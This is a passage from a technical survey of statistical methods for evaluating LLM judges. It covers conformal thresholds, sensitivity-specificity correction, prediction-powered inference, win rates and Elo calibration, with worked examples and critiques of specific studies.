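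All these guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, so thresholds, like calibration maps, can fail on a new benchmark. A SCOPE threshold fitted on RewardBench for Qwen2.5-32B gave an error rate of 20.3% on Chatbot Arena, twice the target. A threshold fitted on Chatbot Arena gave an error rate of only 3.8% on RewardBench, but it accepted 71% of verdicts, compared with 98% for a threshold fitted on RewardBench itself. Smaller changes can be harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met their target in more than 90% of splits.

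Badshah and colleagues removed pairs that people had called ties, so the 10% limit applies only to pairs with a human preference. A system in use can't remove ties in advance. Suppose people would call 20% of the accepted pairs ties, and the judge always picks a winner. If ties count as errors, a 10% error rate on the remaining pairs gives an overall error rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%. A judge that can declare ties would need a different definition of error.

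Accepted cases are also easier than average. In the chatbot data, an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on pairs the judges accepted, compared with 82% on pairs where they abstained. Abstaining on harder pairs is sensible, but an error rate measured on accepted pairs does not measure how often the judges would be wrong on the rest.

The guarantees also depend on the reference labels being correct. When Badshah and colleagues flipped a random 5% of the calibration labels for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 6% of verdicts instead of 25%. Systematic faults are more dangerous because they may not lower the judge's measured accuracy. If the annotators and the judge both favour longer answers regardless of quality, their agreement counts as success, and those verdicts pass the threshold.

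## Estimating averages and rankings from imperfect judges

Many people use LLM judges only to estimate what share of a model's answers is correct, what average rating people would give them, how often people would prefer the model to another, or where it ranks. These results all depend on averages, so errors in individual judgments matter only if they don't cancel out. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and the other half 0.5, and 70% of the answers in each half are correct. The judge is miscalibrated at both values, but its average of 0.7 is right. When the errors don't cancel out, a developer can often correct the average without correcting any individual judgment.

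### Correcting the share of correct answers

Suppose a judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct. Its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the share of all answers that the judge marks correct is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

With a true accuracy of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6, so the raw estimate is too high by 0.1. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

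θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). The formula doesn't change individual verdicts, so the judge in the example is still wrong about 20% of the answers.

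This judge overestimates accuracies below 0.75 and underestimates those above. Because the bias varies with accuracy, subtracting 0.1 from every model's score would not correct it. The judge also makes models look more alike, since true accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6 become raw scores of 0.60 and 0.66.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

In practice, one has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set. With n judged answers, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

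[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

If the same judge evaluates 1,000 answers and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the 95% margin of error is ±0.10. The second and third terms, which come from the calibration set, make up three quarters of the variance. Treating the two error rates as known would shrink the margin to ±0.05, but that interval would contain the true accuracy only about two thirds of the time. In simulations with these settings, Lee and colleagues found that the full interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was.

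The denominator makes weak judges very costly. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, dividing by (0.2)² multiplies the variance by 25.

### When human labels alone do better

Judging more answers can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the calibration set. Even with unlimited judged answers, the margin in the example is ±0.09. But if the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the model's answers, the share of them that are correct estimates the model's accuracy with a margin of ±0.07, without using a judge.

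Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge has the lower variance, assuming that it can judge unlimited answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854. When both are 0.9, the corrected judge has the lower variance for true accuracies between 0.17 and 0.83. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of answer pairs.

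Better judges may not solve this when the labels are individual human choices. If 80% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, even a judge that always picks the answer most people prefer agrees with a single person only 80% of the time, which is below the threshold.

### Prediction-powered inference

The formula can be extended to rating scales, but it then needs a full table of how often each human rating leads to each judge rating. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by estimating only the judge's average error:

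estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the labelled answers.

Suppose a judge's ratings average 3.9 over 10,000 answers. On 200 other randomly chosen answers, human ratings average 0.4 lower than the judge's, so the estimated average human rating is 3.5. The judge may have rated some of the 200 answers two points too high and others one point too low. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error overall, but the more the errors vary, the wider the confidence interval.

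A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled ones).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate that ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's output follows the human labels. PPI also works for binary verdicts, so we can compare it with the other methods on the same example, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 randomly chosen labelled ones.

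| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| Sensitivity–specificity correction | ±0.103 |
| PPI | ±0.068 |
| PPI++ with the best λ (0.52) | ±0.057 |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 290 human labels would be. The sensitivity–specificity correction does worst because it uses the labelled answers only to measure the judge's errors, not to estimate the model's accuracy directly.

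Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with many randomly chosen labels, PPI has a lower variance than the sensitivity–specificity correction unless the judge is perfect. They also show that, for binary labels, no standard estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. For ratings, a flexible calibration map can reduce the variance further. A poor map makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, so calibration matters less for averages than for individual answers.

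They tested the methods on Claude Opus 4's win rates against three other models. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 human choices, and a random 10% of these were used as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with the sensitivity–specificity correction. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals at most about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges added no visible precision. Both judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak on this task.

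*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). If the two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally often in both directions, PPI++ can cut the variance of the estimate by at most (2 × 0.68 − 1)², or about 13%. Collecting 15% more human labels would give the same reduction.

### Estimating the quality of a search engine

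*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used PPI to evaluate product search at Amazon. The measure is Precision@4, the share of the top four results that are relevant to the query, averaged over queries. Humans label each result as relevant or irrelevant. The judge does the same, but also picks one of six confidence phrases, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain", which *PRECISE* converts into a probability of relevance. Precision@4 can take five values for each query, so *PRECISE* averages a graded quantity, but it doesn't test ordinal ratings.

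The method computes the expected Precision@4 by summing over all 16 combinations of relevant and irrelevant results. For this measure, the sum equals the average of the four probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the expected Precision@4 is 0.6.

On a public set of shopping queries, 30 labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 300 unlabelled queries reduced it to 3.45, about as much as labelling 20 more queries would. Adding more unlabelled queries did not clearly reduce it further. For 60,000 unlabelled queries, the study reports 4.45 in one table and 3.50 in another.

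The researchers then used 100 labelled and 8,400 unlabelled queries to compare two ways of rewriting customers' queries in an Indian shopping app. By the stricter definition of relevance, the estimated Precision@4 was 55.3% without rewriting, 60.3% with the simpler method and 59.4% with the more elaborate one. In a live test, daily sales rose by 4.1% with the simpler method and 1.7% with the other. This is weak evidence for the estimates, though Divekar and Majumder present it as confirmation. The elaborate method was slightly ahead for the top one or two results, and the 100 human labels alone favoured the simpler one.

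### Stable error rates or a random sample

The sensitivity–specificity correction and PPI fail in different circumstances. Suppose the labelled answers come from an older test on which 75% of answers were correct. The judge in the example marks 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them correct, so its average error there is zero and PPI leaves the raw 0.6 on the new test unchanged, although the true accuracy is 0.5. The sensitivity–specificity correction returns 0.5 because it doesn't depend on the share of correct answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

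It does depend on the judge having the same error rates on the old and new answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher. The table shows the estimated differences.

| Judge | Raw | Shared error rates | PPI++, separate labels for each model |
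|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |

Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When two models share error rates, the correction simplifies to dividing the raw difference by this number. Here, −0.127 / 0.382 gives the −0.33 in the table. A shared correction therefore never changes which model comes out ahead, and if the judge has the order wrong, it makes the mistake look larger.

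PPI++ ranked the models correctly, but its estimates were too high, and three of its four intervals (two per judge, with different numbers of labels) missed the true difference. PPI++ is unbiased when the labelled answers are a random sample, so an unlucky sample may be responsible. On mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate, all four PPI++ intervals contained the true difference. Sharing error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead there, even though the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models.

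Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. This relaxes the assumption but needs more labels.

### From mean scores to win rates

A pairwise verdict only ranks two responses relative to each other, so averaging verdicts over many prompts gives a model's win rate against a particular opponent. The methods for binary verdicts still apply, with "people prefer A" in place of "the answer is correct".

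Correcting win rates for a judge's errors doesn't always improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots in 100 random splits of Chatbot Arena data, with 10% of the pairs labelled. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never gave exactly the same ranking as human choices, and the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, correction lowered the share of exact matches from 86% to 46%, because the raw ranking was already good and the estimated error rates added noise. With 40% of the pairs labelled, correction raised it from 61% to 75%.

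A win rate can also replace a mean score when the judge rates each answer separately. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes taking the difference between the judge's scores for two answers to the same prompt. A map fitted on labelled pairs converts this difference into a probability that the first answer is better, and averaging these probabilities over all prompts gives the win rate. This works if a given score difference means the same thing on new prompts as on the labelled ones.

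To support this, Sood reanalysed 480 answers scored by a GPT-4.1-nano judge, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.39, and 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. However, when the judge gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better in 73.6% of pairs. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality.

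The data don't show this. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that they order about 63% of pairs the same way. The judge ordered 64% correctly, counting ties as half. Most of these pairs combined answers to different prompts. Only 49 had the same prompt, and the judge gave equal scores in 23 of them. It ordered 22 of the other 26 correctly, including all 18 that contained a deliberately unhelpful answer but only four of the remaining eight.

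The stronger argument for win rates is that they are easier to interpret than differences on an arbitrary scale. But a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning answers are. A model that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and dangerously wrong on the rest has a win rate of 60%, so Sood advises against using win rates alone for safety thresholds.

### Ratings from many opponents

A model's win rate also depends on its opponent, and models all get similar win rates against a very strong or very weak one. Leaderboards therefore combine results against many opponents into *Elo ratings*, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A 100-point lead means about a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

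*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) tests how well LLM judges can reproduce Elo ratings based on human votes. Eight judges each assessed about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models on LMArena. They saw each pair in both orders and scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. Kargi and Salinas averaged the score differences into a single lead, s.

When each comparison counted only as a win, tie or loss, the judges ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. But the ratings were off by an average of 45.9 points, mainly because they were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. A judge that consistently detects small differences will pick the better model more often than people do, which spreads the ratings further apart.

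Kargi and Salinas replaced each result with the probability σ(βs), where σ is the logistic function and s is one model's lead over the other, and fitted β to human choices. With β = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.62 and a lead of 4 gives 0.88. For each model tested, they fitted β only on comparisons between the other models, so a new model needs no human votes. The average error fell to 17.9 points, while the rankings hardly changed.

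Most of the gain comes from shrinking the scale rather than from information in the size of the lead. Counting every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25 gave an average error of 17.5 points, though the researchers picked 0.75 after seeing the results. Accurate ratings also didn't require well-calibrated individual probabilities. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest ECE of the eight judges (0.10) but the most accurate ratings, with an average error of 13.6 points.

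The researchers also used conformal prediction to put an interval around each rating, treating each model as one case. Using probabilities instead of wins and losses reduced the judges' typical interval widths from 132–261 points to 74–143, and 92% to 96% of the intervals contained the human rating. Even a 74-point interval is too wide to separate models that people find nearly equal.

The value of β transferred well to newer models and to a French dataset for five of the judges, but the conformal threshold did not. Reusing the threshold gave 71% coverage on the newer models and 82% on the French data, below the intended 90%. Recomputing it from human ratings in the new data raised coverage to about 94% on both. On the French data, the two Qwen judges' score differences were hardly related to human choices, and using probabilities made their rankings much worse.

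Elo ratings, like other Bradley–Terry scores, assume that preferences are transitive, with no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Win rates against a fixed opponent don't rely on this assumption, but the resulting ranking depends on which opponent is used. In such a cycle, C looks better than B when both are compared with A, although B usually beats C.

Leaderboards may also use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, in which case the human labels aren't a simple random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to this situation. Its inference remains valid even if the preference model used to produce the ranking is wrong.
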